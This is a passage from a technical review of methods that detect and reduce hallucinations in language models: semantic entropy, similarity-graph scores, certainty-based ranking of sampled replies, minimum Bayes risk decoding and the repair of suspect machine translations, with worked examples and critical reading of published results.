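On CoQA, the ten sampled answers had fewer than two distinct meanings on average, even when the model answered wrongly. The passage may have led the model to repeat the same wrong answer, although CoQA's questions were also easier.

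The larger test by Farquhar and colleagues covered five sets of questions and six open models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering. The researchers left out the passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. They also tried to detect only confabulations, a narrower category than hallucination as defined here. Confabulations are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, such as when a model names a drug's target correctly in one sample and incorrectly in another.

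Later tests on answers generated from sources were much less favorable. In the 2026 comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on short questions answered from memory but 0.42 on *RAGTruth*, which is worse than guessing. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that uncertainty estimators mostly became less reliable when the prompt included documents.

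### Scores from a graph of similarities

Clustering ignores that "Mississippi" is closer in meaning to "Tupelo" than "Memphis" is. Lin and colleagues keep the degree of similarity by treating the samples as points in a graph and connecting each pair with a weight w, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. In the Presley example, the weight is 0.9 between two Tupelo replies, 0.5 between a Tupelo reply and the Mississippi reply, and 0 between the Memphis reply and any other. Each reply has a weight of 1 with itself.

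The degree of a response is the sum of its weights, Dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. Dividing it by the number of samples m gives a confidence score for that response:

C(x, sᵢ) = Dᵢ / m

Each Tupelo reply has a degree of 3.3 and a confidence of 0.66. Mississippi has 2.5 and 0.50, and Memphis 1 and 0.20. This is the Agreement Score in another form, with entailment averaged over both directions. Averaging gives "Mississippi" partial credit for following from the Tupelo replies, but it still ranks below them. The corresponding uncertainty of the whole set is

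U(x) = (m² − Σᵢ Dᵢ) / m²

which equals 1 minus the average confidence, or 0.46 here.

A second score estimates how many meanings the samples contain, without forcing each one into a cluster. Let W be the table of weights, D the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I the matrix with ones on its diagonal. The method forms the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

and computes its eigenvalues λₖ, numbers that show how nearly the graph falls into separate groups. If every weight were 0 or 1 and the samples formed cleanly separated groups, L would have one eigenvalue of zero per group. With intermediate weights, an eigenvalue near zero still indicates a nearly separate group. The score therefore counts each eigenvalue by how far it is below 1:

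U(x) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

For the Presley replies this comes to 2.31, which is between the 2 clusters there would be if "Mississippi" counts as agreeing with "Tupelo" and the 3 if it doesn't. A third score, eccentricity, uses the same matrix to give each response a position in space. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes eccentricity as the spread of these positions around their center.

On TriviaQA, LLaMA 13B answered about 62% of questions correctly. Keeping only the half of its answers with the lowest degree-based uncertainty raised accuracy to around 90%. Lin and colleagues used 20 samples in most tests, but three already helped considerably. The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph score computed from it, and entailment worked best.

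They also tried treating any two responses that don't contradict each other as similar, and one of their examples shows the risk. Asked why a plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, a model gave ten answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Most of the answers were poor, but hardly any contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based score was low. The entailment-based score was high.

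When token probabilities are unavailable, however, Agnimo and colleagues recommend contradiction-based graph scores for short answers and for long answers written from memory. This may be partly because long answers often mention different facts without disagreeing, and entailment-based scores count such differences as uncertainty. The contradiction-based scores did less well at detecting unfaithfulness to a source.

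Other methods also replace strict clusters with degrees of similarity. Kernel language entropy, which Agnimo and colleagues included in their comparison, computes an entropy directly from the similarity graph. A 2026 successor, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, groups the samples into soft communities.

### Scores of a response and scores of a query

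Some of these scores describe one response, while others describe the whole set of samples and therefore the query that produced them:

| Score | Describes | Value in the Presley example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement Score, mutual entailment | a response | Tupelo 1.9, Mississippi 0.3, Memphis 0 |
| Degree-based confidence | a response | Tupelo 0.66, Mississippi 0.50, Memphis 0.20 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | the query | 0.95 |
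| Eigenvalue score | the query | 2.31 |
| Degree-based uncertainty | the query | 0.46 |

Only a response-level score can rank candidates for the same input. Semantic entropy is 0.95 for this query whether the system returns Tupelo or Memphis, so it can help the system decide whether to answer, but not which answer to give. The Agreement Score is response-level, so a system can return the candidate that scores highest. This approach is closely related to minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation.

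A query-level method can also score individual responses if the program records which cluster each one belongs to. The score is the share of samples in that cluster, which is 0.6 for each Tupelo reply and 0.2 for each of the other two. Semantic density, which Agnimo and colleagues also tested, measures how closely the samples resemble a particular response, giving more weight to more probable samples. Its average AUROC was 0.75 on short answers from memory, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy, but only 0.45 on *RAGTruth*.

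A query-level score may be better at its own task than it appears when used to judge individual responses. If a test includes both the Tupelo reply and the Memphis reply, the pair counts as a tie because both have the same semantic entropy. Lin and colleagues found that response-level scores usually predicted the correctness of individual answers better than query-level scores did.

The hallucination labels in *RAGTruth* belong to existing responses, but Agnimo and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten new samples for each input. The score could therefore vary with the input's difficulty, but not with what the annotated response said. This probably explains some of the weak result, though not why it fell below chance.

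### Longer responses

Entailment models are fairly accurate on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against hand labels for 300 answers, and it classified equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. But clustering the five Presley replies takes five comparisons, and with 92.7% accuracy and independent errors, all five would be right only 68% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 for most of their clustering because its output agreed well with human judgments.

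Paragraphs cause a different problem, even for a perfect entailment model. Two paragraphs rarely entail each other, because a single detail in only one of them prevents it. Responses in *RAGTruth* average 194 tokens. If no two of ten such samples entail each other, each forms its own cluster, and discrete semantic entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30 whether or not the responses contain hallucinations.

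Agnimo and colleagues describe LUQ, a score for long text that leaves out the neutral label and compares entailment only with contradiction, so omitting a detail lowers agreement much less. In the earlier example, "Mississippi" as premise gave "Tupelo" an entailment probability of 0.1 and a contradiction probability of 0.05. LUQ would score that as 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or 0.67.

Another solution is to check a long response in smaller pieces. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) presents a method that scores each sentence against other sampled responses. If qₙ is 0 when sample n supports the sentence and 1 when it does not, the score with N samples is

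(1/N) × Σₙ qₙ

A sentence that four of five samples do not support would score 0.8. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to make the comparison: similarity of word representations, questions that should have the same answer in both texts, word frequencies, an entailment model, and a prompt to a language model.

The prompt version was clearly the most accurate on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, but it took a lot of computation to run. The test measured factuality, since GPT-3 received no source. *SelfCheckGPT* acknowledges that one sentence can mix true and false information. For example, "He was born in Tupelo in 1935" would get one score for both the place and the year.

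Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide paragraphs into individual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The program computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averages the results over all questions about that claim. Regenerating the sentence wouldn't work, because a biography might continue with the person's family in one sample and their profession in another. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

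Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, also score the uncertainty of individual facts. They warn that an uncertainty score for a whole text can be low even when some of its facts are wrong. They tested their method by asking four models for biographies of 77 people who don't exist, with names such as "Albert Einstan". A model should refuse, and a good uncertainty score should be higher for an invented biography than for a refusal. Their method's AUROC was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the best alternative's.

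That gain is hard to interpret because the score is required to rise with the number of facts in the response. A refusal contains few facts, so such a score would separate refusals from invented biographies even if it didn't measure uncertainty.

### Cost and cheaper comparisons

Generating the samples usually takes the most compute. With ten samples, the model generates ten responses instead of one, or eleven if the system separately generates the answer it returns. The Agreement Score then needs an entailment call for every ordered pair, or 20 calls for 5 samples, 90 for 10 and 380 for 20. Clustering needs fewer calls when the samples agree. The five Presley replies take 10 calls, and ten replies with the same meaning take 18. Kuhn and colleagues report that their entailment model compares a pair of short answers faster than the main model generates a single token.

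Checking a paragraph claim by claim takes much more computation. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' study contained about seven claims each. With two questions per claim and three new answers per question, one biography would require about 42 additional answers, plus the model calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

One way to reduce the computation is to make each sample more informative. Ordinary sampling may return "Tupelo" many times before it produces a different answer. The method in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) instead steers the model toward responses with different meanings. These responses no longer appear in proportion to their probability, so the share of samples that give an answer can't be used as its probability.

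*CSS* (2024) compares responses with less computation by replacing the entailment model with a text encoder. The encoder turns each response into a list of numbers, and CSS computes the graph scores from those. Ten samples then need ten encoder runs instead of 90 entailment calls. But the resulting similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that "Tupelo, Mississippi" implies "Mississippi" but not the reverse.

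One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 successor to *SelfCheckGPT*, only counts words. It gives a word t the probability

p(t) = (count of t + 1) / (number of words in all the responses + number of different words)

The five Presley replies contain 28 words in total, 11 of them distinct. "Tupelo" occurs three times and gets a probability of 4/39, or 0.10, while "Memphis" occurs once and gets 2/39, or 0.05. The module then adds the probabilities of words with nearly the same meaning, and gives a lower certainty score to a response made of improbable words. Word counts ignore how the words relate to each other. If other samples mentioned that Presley moved to Memphis, "Memphis" would become more probable, and the false claim that he was born there would look more certain.

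Some methods combine agreement with probability. Cocoa multiplies a probability-based uncertainty score by the average dissimilarity between responses, so the result is high only if the response is improbable and the responses disagree. Agnimo and colleagues tested a version based on the summed log-probability. Its average AUROC was higher than that of the sum alone on short answers from memory (0.73 against 0.71) and on long ones (0.61 against 0.56), but slightly lower on *RAGTruth* (0.62 against 0.64).

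## Choosing the most certain of several responses

A system that can score certainty can generate several responses to one input and return the one with the highest score. This requires no further training and no comparison of the responses with the source. Wan and colleagues tested the idea on dialogue in a paper posted in October 2023 and presented in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. With one small model, choosing by certainty eliminated almost three quarters of the unfaithful replies on one collection of conversations but hardly any on another.

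### The method and the test

Wan and colleagues call the method certainty-based response ranking (CRR). For each input, the program

1. samples five responses from the model,
2. computes a certainty score for each,
3. sorts them and returns the top one.

P-CRR scores each response by the mean log-probability of its tokens. S-CRR uses the Agreement Score, which needs only the text of the responses. The two methods can select different responses. If the model samples four responses that place Presley's birth in Mississippi and one that places it in Memphis, S-CRR will not return the Memphis response, but P-CRR will if that response has the highest mean log-probability.

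Wan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on FaithDial, the corrected version of *Wizard of Wikipedia*: GPT2-small (117 million parameters), T5-base (220 million), GPT2-medium (345 million) and OpenLlama-3B (3 billion). All were small even for 2023. Each model received the source and at most one earlier turn of the conversation. The test inputs came from FaithDial and from two datasets the models had not trained on, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. The team generated replies with beam search (beam size 5), top-k sampling (k = 50), and nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) combined with the same top-k limit. The FaithCritic classifier labeled each returned reply as faithful or hallucinated.

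### Correlation between certainty and hallucination

Wan and colleagues sampled five replies for each FaithDial test input to calculate the weak correlations with hallucination mentioned earlier. For probabilistic certainty, the correlations ranged from −0.173 for OpenLlama-3B to −0.265 for GPT2-small. For the Agreement Score, the strongest was −0.165.

The paper emphasizes that these relationships are highly significant, but such small p-values mostly reflect the number of replies. For GPT2-small, the test of whether faithful replies had higher probabilistic certainty gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰. FaithDial's test set has 7,101 turns, and if half of them are the wizard's, five samples for each come to nearly 18,000 replies. With that many, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant at the 1% level. (The paper prints the same p-value, 9.17 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹, for T5-base and OpenLlama-3B, which is probably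 a copying error.) The square of the correlation is more informative. For −0.265 it is 0.07, so probabilistic certainty accounts for about 7% of the variance in the labels. The Agreement Score accounts for less than 3%.

The 7% figure understates how useful the score is. Only about 9% of GPT2-small's replies were hallucinated with this decoding method, and a correlation with such a rare label stays low even if the score separates hallucinated replies from the rest fairly well. If certainty is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, a correlation of −0.265 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.75, and −0.165 to roughly 0.66.

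Ranking also requires a score that can distinguish among five replies to the same passage, which these correlations don't measure. They pool the replies to all inputs, so a score could correlate with hallucination just by being lower for difficult passages. *CQC-RAG* (2026), which presents a method for selecting retrieval-augmented answers, cites work that stresses the ability to distinguish among answers to the same question. The ranking experiments test this ability directly.

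### How much ranking helped

These are the results for GPT2-small with nucleus sampling:

| | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful without ranking (%) | 91.2 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Faithful with S-CRR (%) | 95.7 | 40.8 | 15.1 |
| Faithful with P-CRR (%) | 97.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Unfaithful replies eliminated by S-CRR (%) | 51 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Unfaithful replies eliminated by P-CRR (%) | 73 | 19 | 2.5 |

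On FaithDial, P-CRR reduced the share of unfaithful replies from 8.8% to 2.4%. On TopicalChat, 83% of replies were still unfaithful after ranking. Ranking cannot help if none of the five candidates is faithful, which must happen often on TopicalChat. If each reply there had an independent 14.6% chance of being faithful, 55% of inputs would have at least one faithful candidate. The real share is probably lower, because replies to the same input resemble each other. Without knowing the real share, one can't tell whether there were few faithful candidates or P-CRR ranked them too low.

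FaithCritic's label errors may also hide some of the benefit, because TopicalChat's sources are about ten times as long as the passages FaithCritic was trained on.

Another likely reason the method worked best on FaithDial is that a model trained on that collection's corrected replies learns to give faithful replies a high probability. Wan and colleagues trained all their models on the corrected replies, so their results don't show whether ranking helps a model that learned to go beyond its source.

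They also varied the number of candidates, using GPT2-small on FaithDial:

| Faithful (%) | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, P-CRR | 97.6 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, S-CRR | 95.7 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| Top-k sampling, P-CRR | 95.6 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Top-k sampling, S-CRR | 89.9 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Beam search, P-CRR | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Beam search, S-CRR | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |

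With nucleus sampling, going from 5 to 20 candidates cut the share of unfaithful responses by nearly half for both methods, from 2.4% to 1.3% with P-CRR and from 4.3% to 2.3% with S-CRR. Wan and colleagues conclude that S-CRR improves with more candidates while P-CRR hardly does, which is true for beam search but not for nucleus sampling. P-CRR with five candidates also did about as well as S-CRR with twenty and took much less computation, since S-CRR with twenty candidates requires 380 entailment calls per input.

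The paper does not compare ranking with greedy decoding or a lower temperature. Both make improbable tokens rarer, as P-CRR does, and neither requires extra responses. Switching from top-k to nucleus sampling raised GPT2-small's faithful share on FaithDial from 83.4% to 91.2%. A further change in decoding might have achieved much of P-CRR's gain with a fifth of the computation.

### Beam search and the cases where ranking hurt

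Testing four models on three datasets, with three decoding methods and two kinds of ranking, gives 72 comparisons with an unranked baseline. Ranking lowered the share of faithful responses in nine of them, none on FaithDial. Eight of the nine drops occurred with beam search, including the largest, from 44.1% to 40.6% for OpenLlama-3B on CMU-DoG with S-CRR. The other occurred with sampling, from 26.4% to 23.8% for T5-base on TopicalChat with P-CRR. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

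Presumably the candidates under beam search are the responses left in the beam when the search ends. These often differ by only a few words, so ranking them offers little choice. If the baseline picks the response with the highest total probability, the only difference in P-CRR is that it divides by length. GPT2-small's improvement on FaithDial, from 66.0% to 73.9%, would then come from no longer favoring short replies.

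The unranked results for beam search are harder to explain:

| Faithful on FaithDial without ranking (%) | Beam search | Top-k sampling | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 66.0 | 83.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT2-medium | 71.6 | 87.3 | 93.8 |
| OpenLlama-3B | 68.3 | 90.9 | 95.7 |
| T5-base | 99.3 | 78.8 | 87.7 |

Beam search looks for the most probable response, but for three of the four models its responses were far less faithful than sampled ones. The ordering also varies between datasets. On CMU-DoG, GPT2-small was more faithful with beam search (43.2%) than with nucleus sampling (38.3%). The most probable responses of these models may be generic or repetitive, or there may be a fault in the beam search program, which Wan and colleagues wrote themselves. Either way, the relationship between probability and faithfulness that P-CRR relies on among sampled responses does not extend to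 the most probable responses of all.

P-CRR beat S-CRR in 23 of the 24 comparisons under sampling. The paper says P-CRR "always achieves better performance" on the three models other than GPT2-small, but its beam search results contradict this. With OpenLlama-3B on FaithDial, for instance, S-CRR reached 75.3% and P-CRR 70.0%.

### The content of the chosen replies

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the source says that Guns N' Roses has released six studio albums and sold more than 100 million records. The ordinary reply claimed that the band had "released over 100 million albums worldwide". The reply that S-CRR chose gave the sales correctly, but it also claimed that the model had heard of the band, which is not in the source.

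In another example, which uses the Presley sentence, the ordinary reply was "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee", and S-CRR chose "He was born in Mississippi". The chosen reply is faithful but leaves out Tupelo. An Agreement Score that measured how strongly the other samples entail a reply would be higher for vague answers like this one, although one example can't show that this happened.

A P-CRR example shows how subtle the remaining errors can be. According to the source, Eugen Sandow advocated dietary control in the 1910s and is widely considered the first modern bodybuilder in the West. The chosen reply says that in the 1910s he was considered the first modern bodybuilder. It drops "in the West" and attaches the date to his reputation instead of his dietary advice. The paper presents this reply as an improvement, and it is one, because the ordinary reply told the user that he himself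 was the first modern bodybuilder. But a strict annotator could still mark the chosen reply as unsupported.

The experiments measured only the percentage of replies that FaithCritic labeled faithful. A vague reply, or one that copied the passage and ignored the user's question, would count as a success. No human raters checked whether the chosen replies were as informative as the others.

FaithCritic's possible bias toward the style of FaithDial's edited replies is also a problem here, because the four models learned to imitate those replies. P-CRR and the classifier may therefore both favor that style, which would exaggerate the improvement on FaithDial. The gain on CMU-DoG is better evidence that certainty reflects more than style.

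### Agreement ranking as minimum Bayes risk decoding

S-CRR is a form of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which returns the response with the lowest expected error instead of the highest probability. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write the rule as follows. Let Y be a set of samples from the model, and let G(y, y′) be the gain from returning y′ if y is the right response. The program returns the candidate y′ with the highest value of

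(1/|Y|) × Σ G(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all samples y in Y. If G is the probability of entailment, this is the Agreement Score divided by the number of samples.

The choice of G decides what counts as agreement. Take the earlier case in which a model gives Tupelo a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among three wordings, and gives Memphis 0.4 in a single wording:

| Reply | Probability | Expected gain if only identical wording counts | Expected gain if the same meaning counts |
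|---|---|---|---|
| Each wording of Tupelo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Memphis | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If two replies match only when their wording is identical, a reply's expected gain is its own probability, so MBR decoding returns the most probable reply. P-CRR is close to this version but divides by length. If replies with the same meaning also match, the three wordings of Tupelo raise each other's expected gain, and MBR decoding returns one of them.

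Majority voting is another special case. In self-consistency, a popular method for math problems, a model writes out its reasoning several times and the program returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR decoding with a gain of 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the consensus results of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the same way.

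Ideally, the average would cover the responses people would give. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) notes that the distribution of these responses is unknown, so MBR decoding uses the model's own distribution instead. This is harmless only if the model's usual responses resemble good ones. If four of five sampled replies add Presley's birth year, the year will look like the consensus, and the formula does not check whether it came from the source.

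Research on MBR decoding also suggests improvements to S-CRR. Bertsch and colleagues recommend choosing from one set of samples and judging those candidates against another. The candidates should all be good responses, while the other set should represent everything the model might say. Wan and colleagues used the same five replies for both. S-CRR also inherits the weaknesses of whatever compares the responses. In translation, choosing by a metric that paid little attention to names and numbers led to more errors in them. An entailment model that overlooked a changed date would cause similar errors in S-CRR.

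### The claimed proof

Wan and colleagues also argue mathematically that the Agreement Score can substitute for probability when a model's token probabilities aren't available. In the paper's first abstract, they call this a "theoretical proof". They omit the claim from the later abstract, which they supplied for the conference's website.

The argument makes two assumptions about a large set S of samples for an input x. One is that the probability of a response sᵢ, given that the model has produced sⱼ, is proportional to the entailment between them. The other is that a further sample adds no information about x. The derivation then runs

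P(sᵢ | x) = P(sᵢ | S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ P(sᵢ | sⱼ) ∝ Σⱼ Entailment(sᵢ, sⱼ)

and the last sum is the Agreement Score.

The assumption about entailment doesn't hold for actual wordings, because the model could express the same meaning in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. In the paper's example, "I love Paris" should have a probability close to 1 once the model has produced "Paris is my favorite place", but other wordings share that probability. The middle step is also doubtful, because the probability of a response given all the samples is not generally the average of its probabilities given each one.

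The Tupelo example contradicts the conclusion, because each wording of Tupelo has half the probability of the Memphis reply but a higher Agreement Score. That difference is the main reason to measure agreement. Even a valid proof would concern the total probability of a response, not the mean log-probability that P-CRR uses.

In the check on the other assumption, once the models had generated more than five samples, over 90% of additional ones closely matched the meaning of earlier ones. Drawing many more samples for one input may therefore add few new candidates.

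### Selection on reasoning tasks

Most later work on choosing by confidence uses math and programming problems. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, studied best-of-N selection, the general name for generating N responses and keeping one. Their score uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each position, not only the one it wrote. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

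self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score is 0 when every token is equally likely and rises as the distribution moves away from that. For a single position and a vocabulary of four tokens, it works out as follows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
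| 0.50, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005 | 1.61 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

The third row shows a possible weakness. A model split almost evenly between Tupelo and Memphis would score much higher than one that gave Tupelo 0.70, because the score depends mostly on how strongly the model rules out all the other tokens. The score might therefore be high even when the model is undecided between two facts.

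Averaged across four sets of math and code-reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.0% correctly with greedy decoding, 52.7% when choosing the response with the highest self-certainty, and 56.2% with majority voting. Choosing by confidence was thus less accurate than choosing by agreement, the reverse of what Wan and colleagues found for sampled dialogue replies. Math problems suit voting because their final answers are short and easy to match. On programming tasks, where voting fails because no two programs are identical, self-certainty again beat greedy decoding.

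Kang and colleagues also combined the two signals by giving more votes to more confident responses. With N responses, the one ranked r gets

(N − r + 1)ᵖ

votes for its final answer. Suppose the two most confident of five responses say Memphis and the other three say Tupelo. With p = 0 every response has one vote, and Tupelo wins by 3 to 2. With p = 1 the responses have 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and Memphis wins by 9 to 6. The best setting averaged 56.5%, only 0.4 points above plain majority voting.

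Their results for perplexity are more relevant to P-CRR, since perplexity and P-CRR rank responses in the same order. On math problems, choosing by perplexity favored long responses and responses that never reached an answer, some of which repeated themselves. Results stopped improving after about 16 candidates. P-CRR showed no such problem with up to 20 sampled dialogue replies, but those replies had at most 100 tokens, which leaves much less room for repetition.

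None of these tasks supplied a source of the kind considered here. Their results show that confidence and agreement can help find a correct answer, but not that they can help find one that a passage supports.

### Selection when the model has a source

Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested response selection on summaries and questions about documents that averaged roughly 3,600 to 18,400 words. They generated eight responses at temperature 1.0, chose one, and compared it with greedy decoding. They used majority voting to choose answers to multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o to choose responses for everything else.

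Selection produced a significant improvement in only 3 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. One was GPT-4o on questions about scientific papers, where the score rose from 48.2 to 51.5. For summaries, overlap with the human-written version fell significantly in 19 of 24 combinations. Ratings by a GPT-4o judge fell significantly in 5 and never rose significantly. These scores measure the quality of the answers rather than whether the source supports them, and a choice by GPT-4o does not purely measure agreement among the responses. Byerly and Khashabi report that the problem also appeared with other ways of choosing. One of these, Soft-SC, returns the response with the highest mean token likelihood, which makes it very similar to P-CRR.

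Their explanation is that the samples share mistakes. Models tend to overlook information in certain parts of a long input, often the middle. If the answer is in one of those parts, most samples will miss it, and voting will select a wrong answer.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, provide a closer test of support. They generated 16 candidate summaries of each news article and 64 further summaries for judging them, as MBR researchers recommend. An entailment-based metric measured how well each candidate agreed with the 64. To check the chosen summaries they used several metrics, including FIZZ, which splits a summary into small facts and compares them with the article. These are the FIZZ scores on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, when agreement alone decided the choice:

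| Source of the candidates | Without selection | Chosen by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three older models, sampling | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| Three older models, beam search | 68.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3, nucleus sampling | 25.0 | 24.7 |

Selecting by agreement helped the older models when their candidates came from sampling, hurt them when the candidates came from beam search, and made almost no difference for Llama 3. On XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries, it again raised the score for sampled candidates (16.9 to 26.2) and slightly lowered it for Llama 3 (22.1 to 21.4). Most of the failures in the dialogue experiments also came from beam search. This may be because random sampling produces stray errors that other samples don't repeat, so selecting by agreement can filter them out, while beam search produces few such errors. On CNN/DailyMail, the older models' beam-search summaries also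 scored far higher without selection than their sampled summaries did with it, so changing the decoding method helped more than selection. On XSum, the unselected beam-search summaries scored slightly lower (25.1 against 26.2).

Human ratings differed little with and without selection. Three crowdworkers rated summaries that one of the older models generated with beam search for 50 articles. Average factuality was 4.79 out of 5 without selection and 4.74 with selection by agreement, while informativeness rose from 4.19 to 4.31. With so few articles, either change could be due to chance. But the ratings don't show the large loss that FIZZ measured for beam search, so part of that loss may come from the metric.

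If shared mistakes are the problem, using several different models might help. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe such a system at Meta. It measures agreement by combining similarity of meaning with overlap in wording. They estimate how much independent evidence the samples provide. If K models generate M samples each, and ρ is the correlation between errors from the same model, the effective number of samples is

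K × M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five samples from one model are equivalent to 1.7 independent samples, and adding more samples from that model can't raise this number above 2. Four samples from each of four models are equivalent to 6.4 independent samples. The formula assumes that different models make independent errors, which is optimistic if they are all given the same misleading passage.

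Fang and colleagues chose among eight answers from two models for each question in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions that provides no sources. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 69.5% with greedy decoding to 80.3%. A selector that had access to the correct answers reached 81.5%, so better selection could add little with these candidates.

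Their test with a source comes from Meta's own work, where the system turns regulations into specifications for engineers. Four models each wrote a draft at four temperatures, and the program chose among the 16. Legal experts compared the chosen drafts with ones that lawyers had written:

| Outcome (% of drafts) | Lawyers | Chosen by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 28.0 | 44.5 |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7 | 2.5 |
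| Contains uncited references | 12.4 | 25.2 |
| Misses key sections | 28.0 | 0.8 |

The experts preferred the system's draft in 30 of 37 direct comparisons. Much of the difference in missing sections came from the test format, which showed fragments in isolation, whereas lawyers define a term once for the whole document.

The chosen drafts contradicted the source less often but contained twice as many uncited references. Fang and colleagues say that these are often numbers the model calculated from the text. A correct calculation would count as a supported inference, so not all of these are hallucinations under the definition used here. More importantly, the analysis of failures has no unselected drafts to compare with, so the models might have contradicted the source just as rarely without selection.

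Using more models does not help if all of them receive the same bad evidence. *CQC-RAG* points out that a wrong answer can look confident when the retrieved passages are biased or noisy, and that drawing more answers from the same passages gives the selector no new evidence. It therefore compares answers across several queries, so that agreement no longer depends on a single search.

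## Withholding, rewriting or retrieving again when certainty is low

Ranking always returns one of the candidates, even when all of them are poor. A system that compares certainty with a threshold can instead withhold a low-scoring response, generate replacements, search for more passages or pass the question to a larger model. Replacing low-certainty outputs worked well in machine translation, where researchers first tested it thoroughly. Elsewhere the benefits are smaller and depend more on the data.

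### Replacing suspect translations

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a standard German-to-English translation model and looked for hallucinations among its translations of 1.3 million new sentences. They count a translation as hallucinated only if it is detached from the source sentence. For example, the model translated a sentence about opening the windows of a room and admiring the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They treat a mistranslated name as an ordinary error, although it would be a hallucination under this report's definition.

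Hallucinated translations are too rare to find by random sampling, so Guerreiro and colleagues ran ten detection methods, took some of the translations each method rated worst, and had professional translators label them. Of the 3,415 translations, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had less serious errors and 294 were hallucinated. Of the hallucinations, 118 had no relation to the source, 90 had little relation to it and 86 repeated words or phrases.

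Mean log-probability, the score that P-CRR uses, found more of the hallucinations than any other method that doesn't need a human translation for comparison. It did about as well as COMET, a quality metric that does need one. Detectors designed to find hallucinations did worse. One that looks for repeated phrases made no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 repetitive translations. Another, which looks for identical translations of different sentences, flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinated and 18 were correct.

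Log-probability was the best detector in this comparison, but it was still imprecise. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used the same data and counted 323 hallucinations. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.83 for all hallucinations and 0.94 for those with no relation to the source. With the threshold set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, only 14% of the flagged translations were hallucinated, which means about 2,100 of the 3,415 translations were flagged.

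False alarms do less harm if the system rewrites flagged translations instead of withholding them. DeHallucinator, the method that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. It flags a translation whose mean log-probability is in roughly the lowest 0.4%.
2. It generates ten new translations with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that each attempt comes from a slightly different model.
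3. It scores them with COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs only the source and the translation, and returns the best.

Among 200 flagged translations, this raised the share of correct ones from 33% to 85% and cut hallucinations to about a third. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations arose by chance during generation, since slightly different versions of the model usually translated the sentence properly. Translations unrelated to the source were the hardest to repair.

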